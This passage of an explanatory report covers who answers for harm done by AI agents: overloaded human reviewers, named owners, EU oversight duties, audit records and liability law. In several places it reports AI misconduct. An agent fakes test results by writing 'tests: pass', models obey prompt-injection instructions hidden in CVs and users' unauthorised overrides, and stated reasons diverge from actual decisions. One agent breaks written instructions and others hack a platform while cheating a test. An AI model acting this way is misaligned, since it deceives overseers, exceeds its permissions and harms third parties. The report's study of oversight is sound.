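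A narrower argument, about the limit on punitive damages, could save Tesla $72 million. Florida generally limits these damages to three times the compensation. The judge calculated the limit from the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says she should have used only Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would allow up to $127.71 million. Otherwise, it argues, a company with 1% of the fault for $1 million of harm would pay $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to use the smaller figure if it does not throw out the verdict.

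The jury held Tesla liable for its share of the harm even though it found the driver more at fault. An injured driver suing Tesla might have been less successful. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would receive nothing. The operator can then bear the whole loss, even if a jury finds the company a third to blame.

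### Duties and missing options

None of these methods can establish whose duty it was to prevent a harm. A hospital porter could have stopped the overdose by unplugging the prescribing computer that morning. If an analyst includes the porter's failure to do so in Chockler and Halpern's model, the porter gets a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as the doctor. A sensible analyst would leave the porter out because checking prescriptions was not his job, but that is a judgement about duty, which the analyst has to make before calculating anything.

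One way to exclude the porter is to count only departures from what normally happens. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of causation that depends partly on what is normal, since this affects what people call a cause. Porters do not normally unplug computers, so the porter's failure to unplug one would not count. But a harmful practice can also become normal, as flying with damaged O-rings did at NASA, and a hospital manager could call 300 approvals a shift typical.

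The results also depend on which options the analyst includes. The two sides in Benavides disagree about whether the three missing features were realistic options in 2019, and a formula cannot settle that disagreement. In the hospital example, suppose the doctor checks the dangerous order as carefully as she can in two minutes, which gives her a 40% chance of catching the error. If she is the only person in Mu and Najib's model, she could not have done better, so her responsibility is 0 and the 60% risk counts as unavoidable. If the model also includes the manager, who could have set a quota that gave the doctor enough time to catch 80% of such errors, the unavoidable risk falls to 20%, the doctor's responsibility stays at 0, and the manager's is 0.4.

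## Human approval and named owners

Most organisations name a responsible person in advance rather than calculate anyone's degree of responsibility. That person may be an approver, who must agree to an AI agent's action before it takes effect, or an owner, who answers for whatever the agent does. The idea that a person must be accountable predates AI agents. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) quotes a 1979 IBM training manual that ruled out management decisions by computers because nobody can hold a computer accountable. Requiring human approval seems to address this concern, but it did not prevent the overdose at the hospital, because the approver agreed to it.

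### More decisions than anyone can check

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe what happens when agents produce work faster than people can understand it. They consider software companies where agents write code changes, automated tests check each change, and an employee approves it before release. They define G as the rate at which decisions need approval and H as the rate at which a reviewer can understand them.

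Suppose a reviewer needs 12 minutes to understand one change. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she can understand 40 changes, so H is 40. If the agents produce 30 changes a day, she can study each one, and her approval shows that she understood it. If they produce 400, she has 72 seconds for each. She can still reject any change, but she doesn't have time to work out what each one does and how it might fail.

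This creates a responsibility vacuum, because the reviewer has the authority to approve each change but not the capacity to understand it, and nobody else has both. Matthias's responsibility gap depends on a machine that nobody can predict, whereas a vacuum requires only one that produces more changes than people can properly review. It can arise even when the software works as designed and every employee follows the procedure.

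Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review fails past a threshold, rather than just getting gradually worse as G rises. Once G exceeds some multiple of H, which they call τ (tau), the reviewer has too little time to understand anything and relies on signs such as a green tick. If understanding a change takes at least four minutes, τ is 3, and the reviewer reaches it at 120 changes a day. Better tools and training may move the threshold, but a company can always run more agents without adding hours to the reviewer's day.

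Romanchuk and Bondar argue from assumptions rather than measurements, and the code in their case study is a simplified illustration. They assume that every change needs its own approval and that the company cares more about speed than thorough checking. Many companies probably fit that description, but the sharp threshold is doubtful, because a reviewer with 400 changes doesn't have to spend 72 seconds on each. She could sort them at 30 seconds each, which would take three hours and 20 minutes, and spend the rest of the day studying the 23 that worried her most. How well this works depends on whether dangerous changes look unusual at a glance. A dose of 50 milligrams might stand out where 5 is normal, but a forgotten allergy would not.

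The idea of a vacuum also applies only to individual decisions. The manager who set the hospital's quota had no authority over any particular drug order and therefore cannot fill the vacuum, but can still be asked to explain why it exists. So although a vacuum makes the approver's signature nearly worthless as evidence that anyone understood the order, it does not mean that nobody is responsible for the harm.

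### Why more automated checks can make this worse

A company's natural response to a failure is to add automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can weaken human review in two ways. A reviewer who is short of time uses the evidence that takes the least effort to check, and she can read a list of passed tests much faster than the code itself. Over months, reviewers also get out of the habit of reading code, so they can understand fewer changes in a day.

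The tests may also prove less than they seem to. In one of the paper's examples, a program accepts an agent's work if the output contains the text "tests: pass", which the agent can write without running any tests. If the change later causes damage, the reviewer will cite test results that rest on the agent's own report.

Some invented figures show how safety can improve while human responsibility weakens. Suppose 20 of the 400 changes contain a serious fault. The tests catch ten, and a reviewer who reads some of the code catches five more, so five get through. The company then improves its tests, and the reviewer stops reading. If the new tests catch 14 faults, six get through, one more than before. If they catch 16, only four get through. Customers are then safer than before, although no person has understood any of the changes that harm them.

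So the extra tests may well be worth having, but it would be a mistake to keep counting the reviewer's approval as a further safeguard, or to question her after an accident as though she had read the code.

### Reviewers who have enough time

Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish an overloaded reviewer, who has to rely on the tests, from a complacent one. Even a reviewer with plenty of time can become complacent, because careful checking takes effort and almost never finds a problem. Uber had failed to guard against this automation complacency in its test cars.

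Over-reliance on a machine's advice is a closely related problem, and experience only partly protects people from it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a recruitment experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

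How a company talks about its agents may also matter. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard et al., 2026) reports on a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the study presented the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned less accountability for errors to individuals (down 9 percentage points) and more to the AI (up 8 points). If the effect carries over to daily work, reviewers will miss more errors when their company gives an agent a name and a job title.

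Reminding people that they are responsible may not help much. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars which found that drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take back control. Drivers generally said they accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over in an emergency. They were reporting intentions and might act differently in a real emergency, but the result should concern employers who rely mainly on reminding staff that they remain responsible.

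An employer can test how well its reviewers catch errors. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff watch. The hospital could plant known errors in the agent's drafts, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a patient. If doctors caught 3 of 20, the hospital would know that its approval step was failing and could no longer say after an overdose that it had relied on the doctor.

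### Explaining a decision someone else made

Some employees have to answer for an AI system's decisions but can't change them. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems: six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work involved systems for scheduling, hiring and similar management tasks. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place at the person's workplace.

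The doctors generally made the final decision after their systems suggested a diagnosis or flagged something on a scan. The doctors wanted help judging when to distrust the system. One radiologist would have liked a warning when a scan differed from the system's training images.

At the banks, software approved or refused loans, and employees gave customers the news. Lee and colleagues call such an employee an "explainer-of-record". One said that customers ask her, not the system, why they were refused, because "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one of whom was approved and the other refused. He could only say, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, which the managers thought the system had failed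 to take into account. Even as branch managers, they had few ways to add that information or change the result.

The third group could often depart from the system's recommendation, but doing so was harder than following it. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." At any approval step, an approver who must justify each refusal but never an approval will refuse less often than she should, even if she has full authority to say no.

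Lee and colleagues call the general pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers stay accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the AI. The study is small, and each role appeared in only one kind of work, so it cannot separate the effects of role and industry. It included both systems that follow fixed rules and ones that learn, and few were AI agents that take actions through software tools. The workers quoted describe awkward conversations more than punishment. Still, a larger body of fieldwork also suggests this pattern. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and found that employers expect workers to "communicate, justify, and defend the AI-generated decisions they did not make".

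An explainer-of-record at least gives the customer a person to talk to. But the bank employee in that role has done very little herself to answer for. The customer needs to reach whoever chose the software and decided what it could refuse.

### The case for naming someone

In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who replied agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore summed up the majority's worry: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management, one of the doubters, thought that treating agents as autonomous might be fine when little is at stake.

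Renieris, Kiron, Mills and Kleppe recommended in their article: "Name a human accountable for every decision." They reasoned that courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible and are unlikely to accept "the AI agent" as an answer. The recommendation is their own, as the experts did not vote on whether each agent needs a named owner.

A named owner gives people harmed by an agent someone to question. Shambaugh had nobody, because the owner of the Matplotlib agent was anonymous. The injured patient faces five parties who can each refer her to another, and a named owner would at least tell her where to start. People who know in advance that they will have to explain an outcome also have a reason to ask difficult questions before the agent starts work.

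Naming an owner also makes it harder for people to blame the computer. An article on AIhub points out that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, one person defined its permissions, another designed its training and another authorised its use. This is a good reason to look for the people responsible, but a weaker reason to name only one, since three were involved.

SmarterArticles objects that naming an owner is much easier than giving that person control over the agent. A company can fill in the "owner" box on a form in a minute, and a court or newspaper will look there first. If the owner had little power over the agent, naming them created a moral crumple zone in advance. The panel article's next recommendation is meant to prevent this by governing the whole system and sharing responsibility among those who built, deployed and scoped it. That takes far more work, so a company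 in a hurry may name owners and postpone this second step.

Another possibility is to stop looking for a single responsible person. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* recommends "narrative responsibility", which maps the story behind a failure and distributes ownership across teams. That should help an organisation understand itself, but spreading ownership across several teams recreates the problem of many hands for the patient.

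These proposals are easier to combine if the owner is the first person to answer but not the only one. The patient would write to the owner, who would have to reply by a deadline and obtain explanations from everyone else involved, including the manager who set the quota. The owner therefore needs enough seniority to get an answer from the manager, which a junior doctor doesn't have.

### Meaningful human control

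Philosophers have tried to define what kind of control a person needs to be responsible for an outcome. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a soldier who pressed a button on a computer's advice would count as being in control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

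Tracking means that a system's behaviour would change appropriately if the relevant facts of the situation changed, or if the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it did. The system can include the people who work with the machine. The hospital could test for tracking by altering a patient's record so that the right dose changes, then checking whether the order that reaches the nurse changes too. If the person approving orders would approve 5 milligrams or 50 alike, the approval step adds nothing to tracking.

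Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. At the hospital, this knowledge may be scattered. The developer knows which errors the agent tends to make but has never heard of the quota, and the manager who knows the quota has not asked about the errors. The doctor expects to be blamed, but nobody has told her how often the agent gets a dose wrong.

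On this account, nobody has to approve each action. A well-designed system with a knowledgeable owner could be under meaningful human control while it runs unattended, while a system with an approver at every step could fail both conditions. This is a better test than counting approvals. But tracing requires only that a suitable person exist somewhere in the chain, not that the organisation name that person as the owner. A company whose chief engineer satisfies the condition could still send complaints to a clerk.

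### When an owner is fairly answerable

The usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge, suggest what an organisation must give an owner or approver before holding her to account.

Control requires the authority to stop the agent and enough time to use it. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) draws on an old principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that control fails when a system acts faster than its observer can respond. The PocketOS agent took nine seconds. People can stop an agent that fast only with a delay or a limit set beforehand. The authority must also be usable. If the doctor would lose her job for missing the quota, her right to reject an order is mostly a formality.

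An approver needs to know about both the case and the agent, including the agent's usual errors, recent changes to it, and complaints from elsewhere. The physicist at Tyler had the authority and the time, but AECL had not told him about the earlier injuries.

An approver also needs a say over her workload, because whoever sets it can take away the time she has for each decision. She may have 12 minutes per decision in January and 72 seconds in June, with the same job title. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, writes that a reviewer without the time, training or authority to challenge an AI's answer provides only "accountability theater". He does not mention workload, which may be the easiest of these conditions for an employer to change without noticing.

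| What an owner needs | Doctor with 300 orders | Bank employee explaining a refusal | Manager who sets the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | Yes, one order at a time | No | Yes, by changing how approvals work |
| Time | Two minutes an order | None before the decision | Weeks or months |
| Information | The patient's record, but not the agent's error rate | Often not even the reason for the refusal | Little at first, but could have measured approval times |
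| Say over workload | No | No | Yes |

The manager is the fairest choice of owner here, although the doctor's name is on the order. The missing information does not excuse the manager, who had the time and authority to get it.

An approver who lacks one of these conditions is still answerable for what she could have done, such as querying an obviously wrong dose or reporting that two minutes was too short. An organisation could make this fairer by letting people refuse ownership in writing and say which condition is missing. An objection can easily have no effect, as Challenger's engineers found, so the refusal should go to whoever can supply the missing condition, and that person should be answerable for the agent until they do.

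### Moving ownership upward

Romanchuk and Bondar think an organisation in a responsibility vacuum has three options, each with a drawback. It can slow the agents down to the speed of its reviewers. It can make somebody responsible for batches of decisions, or for the system, instead of each decision. Or it can let the system act on its own and accept liability for the results, which does more to formalise the vacuum than to fill it.

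Slowing down keeps each approval meaningful but gives up much of the benefit of using agents. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) estimates that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and wants governments to outlaw large swarms. That number is one expert's guess, but OpenAI recently set about 10,000 agents to work on a single problem, which suggests that some companies are far from being able to supervise agents one by one.

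Under batch ownership, the reviewer with 400 changes a day would stop approving them individually. She might choose 20 at random and study each for 12 minutes, which takes four hours. If 10% of the changes are faulty, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one that day. If 2% are faulty, her chance is only 33%. After five days it rises to 87%, but by then the agents have produced about 40 faulty changes. So sampling can reveal that a system is bad in general, but it is slow to detect rare errors, and the owner needs a way to undo changes that have already gone out.

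A reviewer who owns a batch can honestly answer for it in a way nobody could for 400 approvals at 72 seconds each. She can explain how large a sample she took, what error rate she was willing to accept, and what she did when the rate went above it.

It is much less suitable when a single error can kill someone. For drug orders, the hospital could use a rule to select which ones a doctor must check. Suppose the software held back any order above twice the usual dose, and this applied to 15 of the 300 orders in a shift. The doctor could spend ten minutes on each and still have seven and a half hours for her patients. The rule would have caught the tenfold overdose. It would also let 285 orders through without a doctor's check, so somebody senior would have to take responsibility for that risk and explain the threshold. The pharmacist would need to know that "verified" no longer meant a doctor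 had checked the order.

Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT Sloan, proposes something similar. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, an organisation would use an "Agent Charter" and a "Reflective Escrow" to decide when an agent should act, ask or step back. Stock markets offer a precedent. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, after computer trading had outrun human supervision.

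Britain has tried to make senior managers in finance personally responsible by law. After the financial crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later covered most financial firms. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If a firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in the post. The regulator has to prove the failure, because Parliament dropped its original plan to make managers prove their innocence.

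One case under the regime resembles that of a company that depends on an AI supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank was managing its main IT supplier properly. It found that he had accepted the supplier's assurances too readily. The regulator could conclude this without first identifying which engineer had made which mistake.

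The regime meets the conditions for fair ownership better than an approval button does, because senior managers normally have the necessary authority, time and information, and largely set other people's workloads. It also holds managers responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions, not for every bad outcome. Its weakness is that "reasonable steps" can become paperwork. A manager who commissions a report on the approval process can cite it as a step taken, even if nobody then changes the quota. The regime also does little for the employee dealing with the customer, who still has to explain the refusal unless the bank gives her a way to refer the question to someone more senior.

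### The European Union's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for selecting job applicants or assessing people's credit, and many medical devices. The hospital's agent would probably count as high-risk if the law treated it as a medical device.

The Act divides the work of human oversight between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must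 support them.

That covers two of the four things an owner needs, authority and information, quite well, but it only implies the other two, time and a manageable workload. A regulator could argue that a doctor with two minutes for each order lacks "support", or that oversight at that pace is not effective, but the Act sets no maximum rate of approvals and does not require anyone to measure the rate. Making overseers aware of over-reliance is also only a modest remedy for it.

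The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Deployers therefore need to check the amended timetable for their kind of system rather than rely on the dates in the 2024 text.

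### Records an owner needs

Even a senior owner with time and authority cannot explain an accident without evidence. The hospital can use the patient's questions to decide what evidence to keep.

| Record | What the owner can explain with it |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent, linked to whoever authorised it | Which agent acted, and who gave it access |
| The agent's version, instructions and permissions at the time | Whether someone had changed it before the error |
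| The information it received, in the original form | Whether the patient's record was wrong or misleading |
| The commands it sent and the responses | What it did, as opposed to what it later reported |
| What the reviewer saw, for how long, and what she decided | Whether she could have studied the order |
| Changes to the workload, complaints and replies | Why she had so little time |

Agent identity matters because agents often use a person's or company's credentials. The PocketOS agent used a token Crane had created, so Railway received what looked like a valid command from its customer. Lee and colleagues cite research by South and colleagues on "authenticated delegation", in which a person gives an agent limited permissions under its own identity and remains accountable for them. Holt's *Chatbot-only governance is over* recommends stronger identity controls along with monitoring and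 rapid shutdown. Identity controls help make shutdown more precise, since an owner may have to stop all fifty agents if they cannot tell which one is misbehaving.

The record must also show who authorised an exception. Roy and colleagues tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job. In some tests, a user without permission asked the model to override the hiring rules. In others, the CV contained hidden or visible instructions to the screener. Without safeguards, the models complied with about 65% of the unauthorised users' requests and about 96% of the instructions in CVs. Clear permission rules and separation of CV text from instructions cut these rates to 1% and below 6% respectively.

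In this design, the software identifies the user and passes that information to the model, regardless of what the user claims. An owner can then distinguish a recruiter who exceeded her authority from an administrator who was entitled to make an exception. If an applicant manipulated the screener, the evidence would be in the original CV, not in a record of the final score.

An agent's own explanation cannot replace these records. Roy and colleagues found that the models' decisions often diverged from the reasons they gave, sometimes even when an attempted manipulation had not changed the decision. They checked the stated reasons against the CV and the rules. This could expose contradictions but could not establish what had caused a decision, so an explanation that passed could still be wrong.

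Most systems record too little about human approvals. As Romanchuk and Bondar point out, an approval after careful reading and an approval after a glance at a green tick leave identical log entries. Recording how long an order was open would help distinguish them, but it would also give the hospital precise evidence against its doctors. If the hospital recorded nothing else, an investigator would see that the doctor spent four seconds on the order but not why. A hospital that times its doctors' approvals should also record every change to the quota, with the reason and the name of whoever approved it.

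## Making companies pay for what their agents do

Named owners and good records cost money, so a hospital may do without them. Liability gives it a financial reason to have them. The injured patient has up to four legal routes, depending on where she lives.

| Route | What the patient must prove | Who pays | Who has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The hospital or developer failed to take reasonable care, and this injured her | Whichever was careless | The manager, or the developer's designers and testers |
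| Employer's liability | An employee was negligent at work | The hospital | The employee she accuses |
| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect injured her | The developer | The developer, mainly about the product |
| Strict liability for using an agent | The agent injured her | The hospital | Possibly nobody |

### Negligence

A negligence claim depends on what a reasonable person would have done. The American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for this in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

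On the figures used earlier, the hospital should expect rushed approvals to injure about 11 patients a year. Suppose each injury does $300,000 of harm, and that giving doctors more time would prevent 80% of the injuries but add $1 million a year in salaries. The extra time would prevent $2.64 million of harm a year, more than it costs, so the hospital is negligent if it keeps the quota. The manager would have to defend the quota in court, and the doctor might appear only as a witness.

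The patient must also prove that the quota caused her own injury, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. She can, because a slower check would have had an 80% chance of catching her order. If the chance were 40%, the quota would still fail Hand's test, because spending $1 million on more time would prevent $1.32 million of harm. But she and every other patient the quota had injured would probably lose. Some American states avoid this result by compensating patients for the lost chance of avoiding injury.

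A claim against the developer depends more on what it could have foreseen. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability law. But courts don't normally require a defendant to foresee the exact accident, and a developer of prescribing software can foresee wrong doses. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the most flexible tool American courts have for dealing with AI developers. That flexibility also makes its outcomes hard to predict. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns, in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), that care that seems reasonable today may look negligent once the industry settles its standards.

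### An employer's liability for its staff

The hospital is liable for its employees' wrongs, but an AI agent is neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), that "AI agent" is a technological label, not an accurate legal one.

To use this route, the patient's lawyer has to show that a human was careless, and the doctor is the obvious person to accuse because the doctor's name is on the order. The hospital would pay, but the court would find the doctor negligent. The lawyer could instead accuse the manager, who is also an employee, and collect the same money. The lawyer would then need evidence about the quota, which is harder to get than the approval log. The route may not work at all if the doctor is an independent contractor, as many American hospital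 doctors are.

The employee may even have to pay in the end. In *Lister v Romford Ice*, a 1957 English case, a lorry driver reversed into his own father at work. The employer's insurer compensated the father, and the House of Lords allowed it to recover the money from the driver. British insurers later agreed not to do this in ordinary cases.

A software supplier can also act on an employer's behalf. PYMNTS describes a lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday, so Workday could be directly liable alongside them.

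### "The AI did it"

Air Canada tried to avoid liability by distancing itself from its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay, because its policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow such refunds after travel.

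In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that claim "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.

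The chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an AI agent in the sense used here. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was using, and nobody had to explain why the chatbot gave a wrong answer.

California adopted a similar principle in a law, AB 316, that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

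The law is simple, but the patient must still prove her case, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or present evidence that someone else was at fault. So the developer and the hospital can no longer blame the agent, but both can blame the doctor. The developer has a reason to do so, because in California each defendant pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. The doctor cannot blame the agent either, having "used" it. A law meant to stop companies from blaming their agents could therefore lead some of them to blame the people who use those agents.

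Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, objects to talk of "rogue" agents. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when companies had claimed an AI system was out of human control, the audit trail later showed it doing what somebody had told it to do. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) adds that he wants to use existing consumer protection and product liability law before considering anything new.

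Ferguson's account does not fit every incident. As Brinsa points out, the PocketOS agent broke its written instructions, though it used only access that people had given it. Ferguson's remarks are not law, and no rule or court decision yet backs them. But the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It plans to seek testimony from AI developers' executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Testifying would make them explain themselves in a way that Air Canada's executives never had to.

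Laws that require intent are harder to apply. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a security test when they got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The main American hacking statute covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. If nobody at a company meant its agent to break in, perhaps nobody committed the offence. AB 316 would not help, because it removes a defence in civil cases but does not remove the need to prove intent.

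Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose solving this with objective standards, such as reasonable care, that don't depend on anyone's state of mind. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts already infer or impute intent when it serves a legal purpose, and that they could attribute an agent's conduct to identifiable people behind it. Their proposal seems safer for compensation than for prison sentences, where a person's actual intent matters a great deal.

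### Product liability and the European directives

In the United States, product liability claims over software may not succeed because courts developed the doctrine for physical goods, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains.

The European Union has removed that uncertainty. Its consumers have been able to claim for defective products since 1985, and it updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The EU has corrected a one-day ambiguity about this date in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

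Under the directive, the patient must prove that the agent was defective and that the defect injured her. But a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume one if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A tenfold overdose might count as such a malfunction. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, she may need to show only that the agent was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused her injury. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

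Two further provisions make it harder to pass the blame to an operator. First, the developer cannot use the doctor's approval to reduce the patient's compensation, because its liability to her stays the same even if someone else's mistake contributed to the injury. (In Florida, by contrast, the driver's 67% share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owes.) Second, the developer's contract with the hospital cannot limit what it owes her. The developer may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

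The directive has large gaps. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not a business's losses. It would not have helped PocketOS, or Moffatt, who lost only money when his refund was refused. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses their AI agents cause. A developer can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. Where they keep it, the law can leave a gap like the responsibility gap Matthias describes.

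Many countries are also late. All 27 member states must change their national law by 9 December 2026, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third had published draft bills. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes differences between the national versions. A patient generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until her country has put it into law, though she may be able to claim damages from the state for the delay. The old rules still cover an agent the hospital was already using, unless a later update changes it substantially.

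The directive does not apply to the hospital unless the hospital built the agent, sold it under its own name or substantially modified it. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring claims against organisations that merely use AI. The patient would still have had to show that the hospital had breached a duty, such as the duty to oversee the agent properly. The court could then have presumed that this breach led to the harmful output, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

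The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims about a hospital's carelessness therefore still depend on each country's law. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by October 2026 the Parliament's centrist groups disagreed about bringing liability rules back.

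### Strict liability, dogs and wolves

A strict rule could make the hospital pay simply because its agent injured someone. France already has a narrower rule of this kind, which requires public hospitals to compensate patients injured by faulty equipment even if staff did nothing wrong. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a 13-year-old burned by a heated mattress during surgery. It let the rule stand, provided that the manufacturer could still be made to pay.

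Strict liability also makes the hospital pay for injuries that happen despite every reasonable precaution. In the earlier example, more time for checks would prevent 80% of the 11 injuries, leaving about two a year and $660,000 of harm. Under negligence, the patients would bear that loss themselves. Shifting it to the hospital gives the hospital a reason to consider using the agent for fewer orders. And since nobody has to prove the doctor careless, she is less likely to become the centre of the case, though nobody has to prove anything about the manager either.

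Common law has long held keepers of wild animals strictly liable for the harm those animals do. In an example from the Future of Life Institute, Farmer Jones's pet wolf escapes and kills two of Farmer Smith's chickens. Jones must pay even if the wolf had always been tame. Keepers of domestic animals are usually liable only if they were careless or knew that the particular animal was dangerous.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous species is strictly liable. But it notes that the user of an agent that misbehaves only rarely and at random may not know it is dangerous. This is a problem if the law judges each agent by its own history, as it does with dogs. It matters much less if the law classifies whole types of agent as dangerous, as it does with tigers, because a tiger's keeper is liable even if that tiger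 has never hurt anyone.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard have developed the comparison furthest. They sort agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, where "domesticated" means how far a responsible person or organisation controls them (described in Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Clear owner | No identifiable owner |
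|---|---|---|
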